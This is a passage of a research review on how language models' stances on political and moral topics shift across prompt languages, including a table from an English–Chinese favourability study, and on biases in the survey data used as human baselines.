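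The neutral point moved more between languages than between models on all 14 topics. Of the systematic variation, 62% was related to language, 26% to the topic alone and 12% to the model. No language leaned the same way on every topic. For example, Portuguese and Chinese were far apart on public transport but close together or reversed on most other topics. The models shared the pattern, so the average of ten models predicted the eleventh fairly well (correlation of 0.61).

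But the systematic part was only 12% of all the variation. The other 88% was differences between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, and came mostly from the wording of the prompts. So comparing one answer in Turkish with one in English shows very little about how the language affects the answer.

Wording may also explain part of the language effect. The researchers had one model translate all the prompt phrases once and gave those translations to all 11 models, so a slightly inaccurate Thai word for "supporting" would shift every model's results in Thai. Replacing a word with a synonym in the same language moved the neutral point by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. The language effect is larger than the synonym effect, but measuring how much larger would require a second, independent translation.

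Amayuelas and colleagues then tested whether the neutral points follow the views of each language's speakers. They compared the points with the World Values Survey on 11 topics and found no significant correlation on any. With only 16 languages, a topic needed a correlation of roughly 0.67 to be significant after their correction for testing several topics, so the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

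The comparison was also loose. The survey has few questions about health services, so attitudes to suicide and euthanasia counted towards "healthcare". A neutral point only shows where a model's general text falls between the model's own arguments for and against. If all three kinds of passage about gender were more conservative in Arabic, the neutral point would not move, even though an Arabic reader would see a more conservative model. The widest gap in the study was on democracy, where general passages in Arabic were nearest to the case for it and those in Japanese were nearest to the case against. That seems unlikely to reflect what Arabic and Japanese speakers think.

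### English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, measured stance more directly. They took 30 issues about the United States and 30 about China from news outlets in both countries. They then sent each of four models 36,000 requests to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about these issues in English and in Chinese. After checking its ratings against human ratings, they used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate each text from wholly favourable to wholly unfavourable.

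The table uses their figures to subtract the share of unfavourable texts from the share of favourable ones, in percentage points.

| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +12 | +19 | −22 | +13 |
| Llama 3.3 | +3 | +8 | −28 | −11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −6 | −14 | −18 | +23 |
| Qwen 3 | −6 | −16 | −14 | +28 |

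All four models wrote much more favourably about Chinese issues in Chinese. Three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, went from clearly negative to clearly positive, so Chinese companies' training can't be the only cause. Lim and Röttger also conclude that Chinese prompts make models less favourable to the United States. On average, the two Chinese models did become less favourable on American issues, but the two American models became slightly more favourable. These averages are a rough measure, because a favourable text about an "American" issue, such as China's report on human rights in the United States, can be unfavourable to America. Lim and Röttger base their conclusion on the issues where the texts in the two languages differed most, such as Taiwan and the South China Sea.

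The study doesn't compare the models with public opinion in either country, so it can't show whether the Chinese answers match what Chinese speakers believe. They may match what people publish in Chinese. On subjects such as Xi Jinping's governance, where the models' answers changed a great deal, censorship makes what people publish differ from what they believe, and a survey in mainland China would have trouble measuring their beliefs. Chinese speakers in Taiwan would presumably reject many of the answers about Taiwan. A model that changes its position with the language is adapting to the text written in that language, and how well that serves the person asking depends on who they are.

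### Errors in the human answers

All these comparisons treat survey results as the truth about what people think, but surveys have biases of their own. Zewail and colleagues collected their main sample online and adjusted it to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. This adjustment can't add the views of people who don't use the internet. The sample averaged about 1,900 people per country (90,802 people in 48 countries), so random sampling error is a minor problem. But the respondents, like the online volunteers in Santy and colleagues' relabelling study, may be more Western in outlook than other people in their countries. If so, the models' errors about non-Western countries could be larger than the study reports.

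Smaller datasets have both problems. For *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, to judge moral dilemmas in six languages. An Arabic speaker on Prolific may live in Cairo or in London. The researchers wrote or collected the dilemmas in English, translated them by machine and checked the translations by hand, so speakers of all six languages judged situations first described in English. Only three people judged each dilemma, too few to show reliably how most speakers of a language would judge a contested one.

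How a study handles refusals can change a country's score. *EvalMORAAL* counts people who refused to answer or didn't know as 0 on the scale from −1 to +1, which is the midpoint. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same survey but counts them as 0 on the original scale from 1 to 10, which is below the lowest possible answer. If a fifth of the people in a country won't answer a question about homosexuality and the rest give an average of 2 out of 10, leaving out the refusals gives −0.78 on the −1 to +1 scale. The first method gives −0.62 and the second −0.87. The two methods differ by about 0.25, which is nearly as large as the best models' average error on that topic, and the difference would be largest where the subject is most taboo.

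People in different countries may also use the same scale differently, which is the problem of measurement invariance again, now between groups of people. Some avoid extreme numbers, and some tend to agree with whatever they read. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues mention this as one reason for converting the scores to a scale from −1 to +1, but applying the same conversion to every country does not remove these differences. If Nigerians choose higher numbers than Canadians on every item, a model that gives both the same number will seem to underrate Nigerians' concern for morality, when it may be right about what they value and wrong only about how they fill in questionnaires.

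Comparison with neighbours would distort the results in the other direction. The moral foundations questionnaire asks how well each statement describes the respondent, from "not at all" to "extremely well", and people judge that partly by comparing themselves with those around them. A woman who prays once a day might call herself very devout in Stockholm but not especially devout in Rabat. When everyone does this, the national averages understate how much countries differ. If Moroccans do care more about purity than Swedes, the true gap is wider than the recorded one, and a model whose purity score for Morocco is below even the survey's figure is further off than it seems. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by asking people in every country to rate the same few fictional characters, since differences in those ratings would show how people in each country use the scale.
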